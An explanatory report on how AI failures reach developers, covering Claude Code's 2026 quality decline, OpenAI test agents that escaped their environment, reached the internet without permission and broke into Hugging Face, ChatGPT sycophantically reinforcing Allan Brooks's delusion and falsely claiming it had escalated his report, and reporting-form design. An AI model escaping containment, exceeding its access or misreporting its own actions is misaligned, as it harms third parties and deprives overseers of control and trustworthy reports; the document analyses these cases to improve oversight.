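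Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with customers.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 files recording Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic identified, though the company's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit. Nolan cites the head of a security firm whose team measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, far more than the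 3% that Anthropic attributed to the instruction about length. The two figures measure different things, and a user who correctly notices a problem may still misjudge how serious it is.

Anthropic wrote that users who had sent feedback through the tool, or posted specific, reproducible examples online, "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, test every change to the tool's standing instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually.

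A dangerous behaviour that appeared only in sessions resumed after an hour would have been just as hard for these tests to find, and users might not have reported it as readily. A programmer loses working time when Claude forgets its task, so they have a strong reason to complain, but someone who receives a harmful answer that sounds helpful may not notice any loss.

### The attack on Hugging Face

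In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced for the test. AI agents running on these models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. This case differs from the others because no test had cleared the models as safe. The test itself led to the harm, and OpenAI didn't realise that it had.

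The order of events comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The other main source is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
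| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a security alert to agents using the message board, and let the test continue |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents | Carried out the main part of the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Announced that it had detected and responded to an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
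| July 17 | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring software | Raised an alert about unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Said so publicly |

Hugging Face therefore recognised the attack first, though OpenAI was the first to establish whose agents had carried it out. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already stopped it by the time the two teams made contact. According to a Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the two companies first communicated about the attack on or around July 20. That is consistent with the question of July 17 if OpenAI was then asking only about its own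 data. OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

It is less clear that Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to the culprit. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also broke into some of the company's internal systems on July 19, the day of the alert. The software may have reacted to that break-in, in which case OpenAI might have found the link without outside help, though only after the damage at Hugging Face.

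Hugging Face's announcement resembles a user report because an affected party described what an AI system had done to it. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack or who had built it, so it couldn't report to the developer and could only inform the public and the police. It had recorded more than 17,000 events, better evidence than almost any ordinary user would have, but still had trouble examining them. When staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attackers' commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff instead used an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on their own machines.

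Most people harmed by an AI system have no security team or logs. A small website might have noticed only that its server was behaving strangely. Something similar seems to have happened elsewhere. Outside researchers later linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* in The Straits Times. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after outsiders made them public.

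Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, also found signs that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching the activity in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, but OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June and didn't stop the tests, so an early report from outside might not have led them to stop either.

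Forlini writes that OpenAI has since begun monitoring its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, strengthened the isolation of models under test and introduced faster ways to stop a dangerous evaluation. The company also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did between July 7 and 13.

### How such cases become known

These cases can't show how often outsiders notice what tests miss. They are known because users complained loudly, a victim went public, or a company chose to explain what had happened. Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Nobody outside the companies can count the faults that tests caught before release, the faults that developers quietly fixed after a few reports, or the correct reports that led to no change. The companies also wrote most of the accounts of what their own tests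 had shown.

Examples of sycophancy spread on social media because they were funny, alarming and common. Delusions that a chatbot reinforces over weeks of conversation are much harder to notice. The user doesn't think anything is wrong, since the chatbot seems to be the one listener who understands, and there may be no single shocking message. In 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a great mathematical discovery. He believed it for weeks, and during that time he had no reason to complain.

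OpenAI was slow to look for this kind of problem. In its May 2025 account of the sycophancy episode, it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

Some of the evidence had been public for a year. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, in which posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone tracking these posts could have seen the increase almost as it happened. The posts don't show how many people used ChatGPT in this way or whether GPT-4o caused the increase, and people who describe a chatbot as a companion are not necessarily complaining.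 But a red team could still have used them as a reason to test how the model behaves over weeks of conversation with someone who is lonely or unwell.

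## How secrecy and restriction keep reports from developers

After Allan Brooks stopped believing in his mathematical discovery, he tried repeatedly to tell OpenAI what ChatGPT had done, at first without success. Many failures that users see never reach the developer's staff. Some of the causes are deliberate practices, such as keeping detection rules secret, limiting who can use a model or protecting users' privacy, which developers often have good reasons to adopt.

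### A chain of losses

Before an engineer can use a report, the user has to notice the failure, recognise it as a fault, find the reporting channel and dare to use it. The developer then has to be able to reproduce the failure. The figures below are invented, and each percentage applies only to the failures that got through the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes | Left of 1,000 failures | What gets in the way |
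|---|---|---|---|
| The user notices the failure | 50% | 500 | Restricted release, which leaves few users to notice anything |
| The user recognises it as a fault | 40% | 200 | Unpublished rules, refusals without reasons |
| The user finds the channel | 20% | 40 | Scattered forms, chatbots that falsely claim to have filed a report |
| The user dares to report | 50% | 20 | Fear of a ban or a lawsuit |
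| The developer can reproduce the failure | 40% | 8 | Unannounced changes, privacy rules |

The developer receives 20 reports, a reporting rate of 2%, and can use eight of them. Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of usable reports, but some can grow more than others. If users noticed every failure, the developer would have 16 usable reports. If everyone who recognised a fault also found the channel, it would have 40. The gain from making the channel easier to find would probably be smaller in practice, since people who report only because the button is easy to find may write vaguer reports.

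The averages also hide which kinds of failure reach the developer. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 failures set back users' work, and users notice 55% of those. The other 100 are flattering answers to people who wanted honest advice, and users notice only 5%. Users still notice 500 failures in total. If the later steps treat both kinds alike, flattery accounts for a tenth of the failures but only a hundredth of the reports, and the developer gets one usable report for every 1,250 flattering answers.

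The real shares are largely unknown, because a failure that nobody reports usually leaves nothing to count.

### Few users, few reports

Developers sometimes let only selected customers use a model that could do serious damage. OpenAI says, for example, that GPT-6 Cyber customers must set up a list of approved internet addresses before sending requests. A restriction like this leads to fewer reports, but also to fewer failures, which is partly its purpose.

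Restricting access can drastically reduce the number of reports. If 500 approved users each held 20 conversations a day, they would hold 70,000 a week. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would then happen about every 14 weeks. If users reported 2% of failures, the developer would hear of this one about once in 14 years.

However, approved users may report much more often than the public. They may have a contact at the company, and some may have agreed to share what they find. If they reported half of all failures, the developer would hear of this failure about every 29 weeks. There is no direct evidence that restricted release lowers reporting, so it is debatable which effect is larger.

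The absence of reports is also harder to interpret than the absence of failures in a test, and a developer can't conclude much from it without knowing what fraction of failures users report. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations and users report a fraction r of those failures, each conversation produces a report with probability pr. After n conversations without a report, the 3/n limit for clean tests applies to pr instead of p, so the developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/(nr). Four weeks without a report from the 500 users (280,000 conversations) would rule out failures more common than about one in 47,000 conversations if r is 50%, but only those more common than about one in 1,900 if r is 2%.

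Approved users also tend to resemble each other. Security specialists are unlikely to ask about a toddler's fever or the translation of a legal term, so a trial in which they report few problems doesn't show how the model would do with the public. A developer can keep most of the protection of restricted access by widening access in stages, adding different kinds of users each time and asking each group directly what went wrong.

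### Telling a fault from a policy

A nurse asks a chatbot for the highest safe dose of a sedative, and it refuses. The developer may have decided that the chatbot shouldn't answer such questions, or this may be a false refusal, meaning the chatbot refused a request that the developer's rules allow. If the nurse can't find out what the rules are, she will probably assume that the refusal is deliberate and look up the dose elsewhere.

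Users face the same uncertainty when answers merely get worse. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level on purpose in March 2026, while the bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning was an accident. In both cases, users could see only that the tool had become less capable. These programmers complained anyway, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice once a week has less reason to dispute what looks like a product decision. Unpublished rules probably keep some reports from developers in this way, although nobody appears to have measured the effect.

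Developers have a good reason to keep some rules secret. If OpenAI's systems find suspicious cybersecurity activity that exceeds "defined thresholds", the company may temporarily withdraw a customer's access to certain models. If the threshold were 20 suspicious requests an hour, an attacker who knew this would send 19. Publishing the exact phrases or patterns that trigger a detector would be worse, since attackers could rewrite their requests until nothing matched.

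But the nurse only needs to know what the developer permits and which rule the software flagged her for breaking, not how the detector works. If the refusal were labelled "self-harm", she would see that the software had misclassified her request, and she could explain why in a report. OpenAI already does something like this for programmers. When it withdraws access because of suspicious cybersecurity activity, the customer's requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". A company that sees this code while testing its own website at least knows which decision to challenge.

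Attackers would also learn from the category. Someone who disguises a request for help with a break-in as a school exercise would learn that the disguise didn't work, whereas someone who asks openly can already guess why the chatbot refused. A developer could limit what attackers learn by using broad categories and withholding them after repeated attempts.

The category also has to come from the software that made the decision. A separate filter that blocks a request can record which rule it applied, but a model refuses because of its training, and there may be no particular rule to record. The model can write an explanation if the user asks for one, but language models also write plausible explanations that are false. For these refusals, the developer could have a second program guess the category and label it as a guess.

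Anthropic made a similar distinction when it shared data about the use of Claude with outside partners. Some of the data described people breaking its rules. Anthropic shared the vast majority of it, including what people had tried to do, and removed only descriptions of how they had got round the safeguards. It gave a brief reason for each removal, so the partners could tell that something was missing and ask about it, which a user who gets an unexplained refusal can't easily do.

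### Finding somewhere to report

Even specialists have trouble finding the right channel. For FLARE-AI, their proposed shared form, Longpre and colleagues talked to researchers who look for flaws in AI systems. Many didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting options or which of them applied to a particular flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Several researchers who had found flaws affecting more than one company's models asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them.

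Ordinary users may know even less, and some turn to the government. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a woman who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a delusional breakdown after ChatGPT told him to stop taking his medication. The agency had received seven complaints that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions. A regulator can investigate a company but can't look up the conversation and repair the model.

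Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT itself to report the problem. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses their conversation, which ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI, and Brooks let him read the whole conversation.

Brooks had taken nearly three weeks to notice the failure, even though he was often suspicious. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf against OpenAI, he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time. He also asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which at first replied that a working theory of this kind would be a sign of genius, as Milton (2026) recounts in *Man vs. Machine*. On May 24, 2025, Brooks asked again in more neutral terms, and Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero.

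When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it eventually admitted that the discovery was false. He then wrote that somebody needed to report this to OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later he asked about the report's status. ChatGPT wrote that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

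ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot could neither start a human review nor see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at the company for four years and knew how its systems operated, but he told Nolan (2025) for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the messages were so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the function since he left.

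A false confirmation can do more harm than a missing button, because people who think they have already reported a problem have no reason to keep trying. Besides Brooks, Adler mentions another distressed user who was misled this way. The man, who died in April 2025, had believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. Nobody knows how many people have complained to a chatbot believing that the company would read the complaint.

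Adler recommends that developers give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly. A developer could also have the software recognise a request to report something and display a link to the real form. None of this would require the developer to reveal secrets.

### What happened when Brooks wrote to OpenAI

Brooks didn't entirely trust ChatGPT's assurances, so he also emailed OpenAI's support team and offered to share full transcripts. He wrote that ChatGPT had convinced him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency about flaws in computer security. He added that he feared for other users.

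In Adler's account, OpenAI sent Brooks some automated messages, then instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered about him. Brooks answered that he was reporting serious psychological harm and asked the company to pass his message to its Trust & Safety or legal team. OpenAI then sent a general explanation of hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact, and suggested he give bad answers a thumbs-down. Brooks wrote again with more detail and files of excerpts, but the next reply didn't address these either.

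According to the complaint, a support agent eventually acknowledged in an email that what had happened went beyond ordinary errors and "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Milton quotes the same email and adds that a person seemed to have written it, though the signature gave no surname. Adler treats the earlier replies as personal responses from OpenAI, while the complaint describes them as automated.

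It is not clear whether the support agent passed the case to anyone who could change ChatGPT, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had been using an earlier version and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The reply Nolan quotes doesn't mention the false claims about escalation. The complaint gives only Brooks's side, and OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. According to Tech Justice Law, the suit had become part of a consolidated California proceeding a month earlier.

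Brooks's report had passed nearly every step in the chain. He had noticed the failure, recognised it as a fault, found a working address and written to it, and he had the whole conversation as evidence. The delay came from triage, in which the company sorts reports by credibility, severity and urgency.

Brooks's emails were hard to sort. An accurate report of a delusion has to describe the delusion, so a hurried reader might see a message about tractor beams and conclude that the writer is confused. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because it receives an enormous number of questions and many of its support staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. But Brooks had asked plainly for the right team, and support staff didn't need to know any psychiatry to recognise that request.

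OpenAI might also have found the problem without Brooks. Adler ran some of its safety classifiers, which are programs that label text, on one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT messages. They flagged 83% of the messages for validating Brooks too much and about 86% for unwavering agreement. The rates varied between conversations, and a high score on one known bad case doesn't show how many harmless conversations the classifiers would also flag. Adler concluded that OpenAI could detect the behaviour but hadn't connected detection to any action.

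### Fear of punishment

A person who tests a chatbot's safeguards in good faith may type exactly what an attacker would type. To report a success, they have to give the company proof that they bypassed its safeguards, which the terms of service may forbid. The company could then close their account or, in the worst case, sue. The 34-author paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for a safe harbour in response to this worry.

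The argument is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence of how many people keep quiet for this reason. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. Among the developers' own forms, Anthropic's allowed it, while Google's and both of OpenAI's did not. Researchers also said the rules on anonymity and on publishing their findings were unclear. Longpre and colleagues infer that people may hesitate to report, but they didn't count the reports people decided not to send.

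They also observe that many people post jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on social media. This complicates the argument, because these people don't seem very afraid of the developer. Some may still feel safer using an invented name on a public site than filling in a company form that asks who they are, and others may want an audience. Researchers could survey people who have found flaws about what they did with them and why. A developer could also compare the reports it receives before and after it promises not to punish good-faith testing.

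Bans stop real attackers, so a developer can't simply give them up, but it can reduce the harm of a mistaken ban. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company's safeguards could cut off an entire account from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and that the company plans to check individual requests instead in most cases. A tester who goes too far would then lose one answer rather than a tool they need for work. Until then, customers can regain access by joining a programme called Trusted Access. OpenAI acknowledges that the programme won't suit everyone, and it is probably least attractive to people who would prefer to report anonymously.

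### Changes that users can't see

On February 12, 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that it had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user's post in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News forum thread, includes a log showing that the older GPT-5.2 had answered in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's explanation in *Cyber Safety* that it rerouted some requests as a precaution. When OpenAI wrote that page, only a test version of one Codex program showed users a notice of the switch. The company promised to add notices to all versions of Codex within days.

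In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users had similarly complained that it was moving emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model without clearly telling them (Tech Edition, 2025). OpenAI said the change was part of new protections for people in distress. The commentary *AI craziness mitigation efforts* treats the rerouting as an attempt to deal with GPT-4o, which it calls the biggest source of such problems, and notes that users hated it. Better protection for people like Brooks may have made it harder for other users to know which model they were reporting on.

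If a user blames GPT-5.3-Codex for an answer that GPT-5.2 wrote, an engineer may try the request on the wrong model, see nothing unusual and close the case. A report filed inside the product may avoid this problem, because the developer's records should show which model answered. A screenshot on social media or a report to an outside organisation doesn't include that record. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, since people use Claude through its website, through other companies' products and in several modes. Most of the forms in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

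Unannounced changes also lead users to doubt their own observations. InfoQ points out that in the Claude Code decline of 2026, Anthropic's changes affected the product but not the underlying model or the API, the interface programmers use to build their own software. A careful user who sent the same task through the API would have seen no decline and might have blamed their own instructions. A lack of openness can also leave users distrustful after a company explains the fault. One user quoted by Fortune (2026) welcomed Anthropic's explanation but didn't trust that the company had fixed everything.

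Developers have some reasons not to announce every change. A note about a new safety filter could alert the people it is meant to catch. Many changes are also experiments that reach only some users, who may judge the new version differently if they know they have it.

Dated change notes can leave out both kinds of detail. Claude Code users could have learned what had changed from a note such as "March 4: lowered the default reasoning level", which would not have helped an attacker. For experiments, the developer could show a meaningless code beside each answer. If somebody included the code in a report, staff could use it to look up the exact version. Version numbers also help after a repair. Anthropic had fixed all three Claude Code problems by version 2.1.116, so anyone who saw the same symptoms in a later version had good reason to report them again.

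Many people won't read such notes. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations in April 2025, but according to Milton, Brooks didn't know about the change when he began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT in May. A notice inside the conversation would reach more people, although users soon learn to ignore notices that appear too often.

### Conversations that engineers may not read

Even when a user correctly identifies the model and version, an engineer may need to see the conversation. Anthropic's privacy rules made this harder when the quality of Claude's answers declined in 2025. The company, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, explains that the rules limited access "in particular when those interactions are not reported to us as feedback". Engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed in order to find or reproduce the bugs.

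A user who reports a conversation therefore tells the developer that something went wrong and also gives staff permission to read it. Someone who complains on Reddit may describe the problem better than someone who presses the thumbs-down in Claude, but only the second person has given Anthropic's engineers access to the conversation.

Letting engineers read every conversation would remove this obstacle, but some people would stop telling chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes if they expected employees to read along. The developer would then miss failures in the conversations where a bad answer can do the most damage. Privacy rules may also make people more willing to report problems, if they trust that staff will see only what they choose to share.

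Letting users consent to share a single conversation preserves most of the protection. Anthropic's thumbs buttons already work roughly like this, but they send the whole conversation. The parent with the feverish toddler might be glad to share the wrong dose but not the rest of that evening's messages about the child. But if the parent sent only the last answer, the engineer couldn't make sense of the error without the early message that gave the child's weight in pounds.

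A reasonable compromise would show the user everything the report would include, suggest sending it all, and let the user black out names or passages. The engineer would then at least know where something was missing. The user still can't consent for other people mentioned in the conversation, such as a friend whose medical history they described, so the developer would need to restrict who reads the report and delete it when the work is done.

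### Evidence that is dangerous to send

If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a user who saves one as evidence or sends it to the developer may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance about such material on its form, while Google directed researchers to a separate page for illegal content. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether the report involves such material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs the user to the appropriate authorities and doesn't let them continue with the ordinary form.

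Other material is legal to possess but still risky to copy. If a chatbot has given someone workable instructions for making a nerve agent, a report that quotes them puts them in an inbox that support staff and contractors may be able to read. The user could instead send a reference number for the conversation, and a small group of specialists could open the developer's copy. This won't work if the developer has agreed not to store the customer's data, or if the user ran the model on their own computer. Then the user would have to describe the problem in general terms and wait for a secure way to send the details.

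The same caution discourages developers from telling each other what they have learned. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models remains useful to attackers until all of them have fixed it, and each company also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Unless the user reports the flaw to every company separately, some may never hear of it. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to all of them, but at its release it could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

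## Designing the form and deciding who receives reports

A developer that wants more usable reports has to decide who may send one, who runs the channel, what to ask on the form and who receives the reports. Other industries faced the same choices long ago. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes how such systems differ along seven dimensions. The right-hand column of the table shows how a developer might apply these to a chatbot used by the general public.

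| Dimension | Options | A reasonable choice for a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, outside people and organisations, companies, employees, governments | Anyone affected submits, the developer receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All of them, with separate handling for security |
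| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | All of them |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous option |
| What follows a report | Sharing with other organisations, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing with other affected companies, disclosure after a fix |

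According to Wei and Heim, few systems pursue both learning and accountability because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A pilot who has to report a mistake to the agency that can fine him may keep quiet. This problem applies less to the parent of the feverish toddler, who would be reporting somebody else's mistake, but it applies to the developer. Allan Brooks's correspondence with OpenAI's support team became part of his lawsuit, and Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

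### Who may report

A report button under a chatbot's answer is available only to the person having the conversation, so a mother who sees her son becoming delusional can't use it. Dai and colleagues count the loved ones of ChatGPT users among the people the system affects, so their reporting mechanism would also be open to relatives.

Reports from additional groups can help even when one group supplies most of the reports. A longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025), cites a study of an emergency room in which staff reports most often identified new incidents, but reports from patients and their families also helped. Another study estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to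 another 7%.

A user's relative often can't see the conversation, so the form can't require a conversation number. It can include questions about which product the user used, when the trouble began and what the relative saw. An engineer probably couldn't reproduce the failure from such a report, but it may be the only warning about a user who thinks nothing is wrong.

Researchers have different needs from ordinary users because they may have a script and hundreds of transcripts to submit. Wei and Heim suggest that hazards only experts or red-teamers can discover may need a separate reporting system. A developer could instead use one form and hide the technical fields from people who don't need them.

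The form should accept near misses too. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A hospital that collected only reports of major harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents. Wei and Heim also warn that product complaints can swamp a system that accepts reports about hazards. A chatbot developer could reduce this problem by offering a separate option for answers that were merely useless.

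### Who runs the channel

The developer is well placed to receive reports because it can look up the conversation and change the model. But Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always record what harm occurred. The developer also has a conflict of interest when it decides whether a complaint about its own product is serious. When support staff sent Brooks instructions for changing ChatGPT's settings, he had nowhere else inside the company to take his complaint.

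A business that buys an AI system can run its own reporting channel for staff or customers. A hospital that does this for an AI note-taking tool can warn its clinicians about a recurring error the same day, though it has to wait for the vendor to fix the software. Ready-made tools exist, such as ServiceNow's *Report an AI case form*, which lets an organisation collect anonymous reports from its units and locations. Botmaker (2026), which runs a platform for building chatbots, has a form that anybody can use without logging in.

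An outside body that receives reports may be a regulator, an agency without the power to punish, or a private organisation. Wei and Heim cite evidence that public reports to regulators improve product safety, especially when the regulator can act on them. But a regulator may not want to invite reports that make its own supervision look poor. Agencies that can't punish can more easily win the trust of people who report their own mistakes.

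The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA regulates airlines, but it had NASA run the system. NASA removes identifying details from reports and, with some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry in the design early on. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

NASA also runs a similar system for the railways, but it has been less successful. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be easier to persuade, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share details of their models. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

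Private incident databases don't need the companies' permission, but they have little inside information. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which is very few given that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. One public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires links to trusted coverage or research, which the parent with the medicine bottle wouldn't have.

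For most users, the developer's own channel is probably the best place to start, because only the developer can match a report to the conversation it describes. An outside body is most useful as a second place to report, for people the developer has ignored and for flaws that affect several companies.

### What the form asks

A short form is easier to complete, but a long one gives engineers more information. Suppose that each required field makes 3% of the remaining people give up. Then 83% of people who start a form with six required fields would finish it, compared with 54% for a form with 20. If engineers could reproduce 40% of the reports from the shorter form, they would need to reproduce more than 61% of those from the longer form for it to produce more usable reports. These figures are invented, but a developer could find the real ones by giving different users different forms.

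Existing forms vary widely. Four of the 12 reporting systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues belonged to AI developers, and the others to security organisations, incident databases, a bounty programme and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. OpenAI's security bounty form had seven fields, four of them required, while the research organisation MITRE's form for reporting attacks on AI systems had 53. The systems also used different categories of harm, so someone who reported the same flaw to two of them might have to classify it in two ways.

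FLARE-AI's designers, who presented the form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, drew on a template from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that the template requires the system's identity, timestamps, a description of the flaw, a way to reproduce it and the policies it breaks. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. For faulty answers, they recommend adding a measure of how often relevant prompts produce the fault. The software fills in some fields automatically.

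The designers then showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who find flaws wanted a short form, and people who receive reports wanted more detail. The resulting form has eight steps and opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children, whether real or synthetic?

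The answers about harm and bad intentions determine which of four types the report is: incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. If the parent noticed the wrong dose before giving it, FLARE-AI would presumably classify the report as a hazard.

For cases involving child abuse material, child-safety experts had recommended two reports. One would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and the other would identify the faulty model without including the material. Longpre and colleagues instead blocked such reports from ordinary submission. That reduces the risk that someone will distribute illegal images, but the developer may not learn through FLARE-AI about the fault in its image generator. The experts also pointed out that people classify such cases differently, so the guidance on which authorities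 to contact appears under several categories of harm.

For other flaws, the user identifies the system and may leave contact details. The form then shows only the questions that fit the case, so a parent reporting a wrong dose doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. Once the user has chosen a product, the form also shows the developer's policies, which makes it easier for the user to say which rule the system broke.

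Some questions changed after the consultation. The form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because researchers had pointed out that flattery might do little harm to one person but a great deal across a population. Testers asked for an "unknown" option in fields that need specialist knowledge. Researchers questioned whether outsiders could fill in a field about the cause of a flaw, since outsiders rarely know whether training data or a hidden instruction was responsible.

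The basic version of the form requires six fields: the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the type of impact and the time. Certain answers may add one or two more. The full form has up to 30 fields. The steps for reproducing the flaw and the conversation number are both optional, so a user can submit a complete report without giving engineers enough information to reproduce the flaw.

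Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to use early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options. They were not designed to show whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. The participants were also experienced at reporting flaws, so they may find the form much easier than a worried parent would.

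### The same failure reported badly and well

The following invented reports describe the wrong dose given by the chatbot that confused pounds with kilograms. The fields come from FLARE-AI, except the expected-answer field, which some researchers suggested during the consultation.

| Field | Bad report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter (required) | A parent | A parent, with an email address for questions |
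| System (required) | The chatbot | ExampleChat 4.2, Android app |
| Time (required) | Last week | 3 March, 11.40 p.m., London |
| Kind of flaw (required) | Other | False information |
| Impact (required) | Physical harm | Possible physical harm; I noticed before giving the dose |
| Description (required) | "It nearly poisoned my daughter!" | "I gave her weight as 26 pounds and got the right dose. Much later it used 26 kilograms and gave a dose about twice as high." |
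| Expected answer | Blank | The same dose as before |
| Conversation number | Blank | Copied from the app |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank | Give the weight in pounds, ask for a dose, discuss other symptoms for about 35 messages, then ask for the next dose without repeating the weight |
| Frequency | "Always" | 3 of 10 long conversations, none of 10 short ones |
| Evidence | A screenshot of the last answer | The messages containing the weight and both doses, with the child's name removed |

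The bad report is sincere and fills in every required field, but an engineer wouldn't know which version to test or that the conversation had to be long. If the developer had kept the original exchange, the engineer could find it using the system and conversation number. If not, the engineer could follow the steps.

An engineer can use the frequency to decide how many times to try to reproduce the failure. If the failure occurs in 30% of long conversations, an engineer who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%. But ten conversations are a small sample, and three failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). At the lower end, the engineer would need about 40 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

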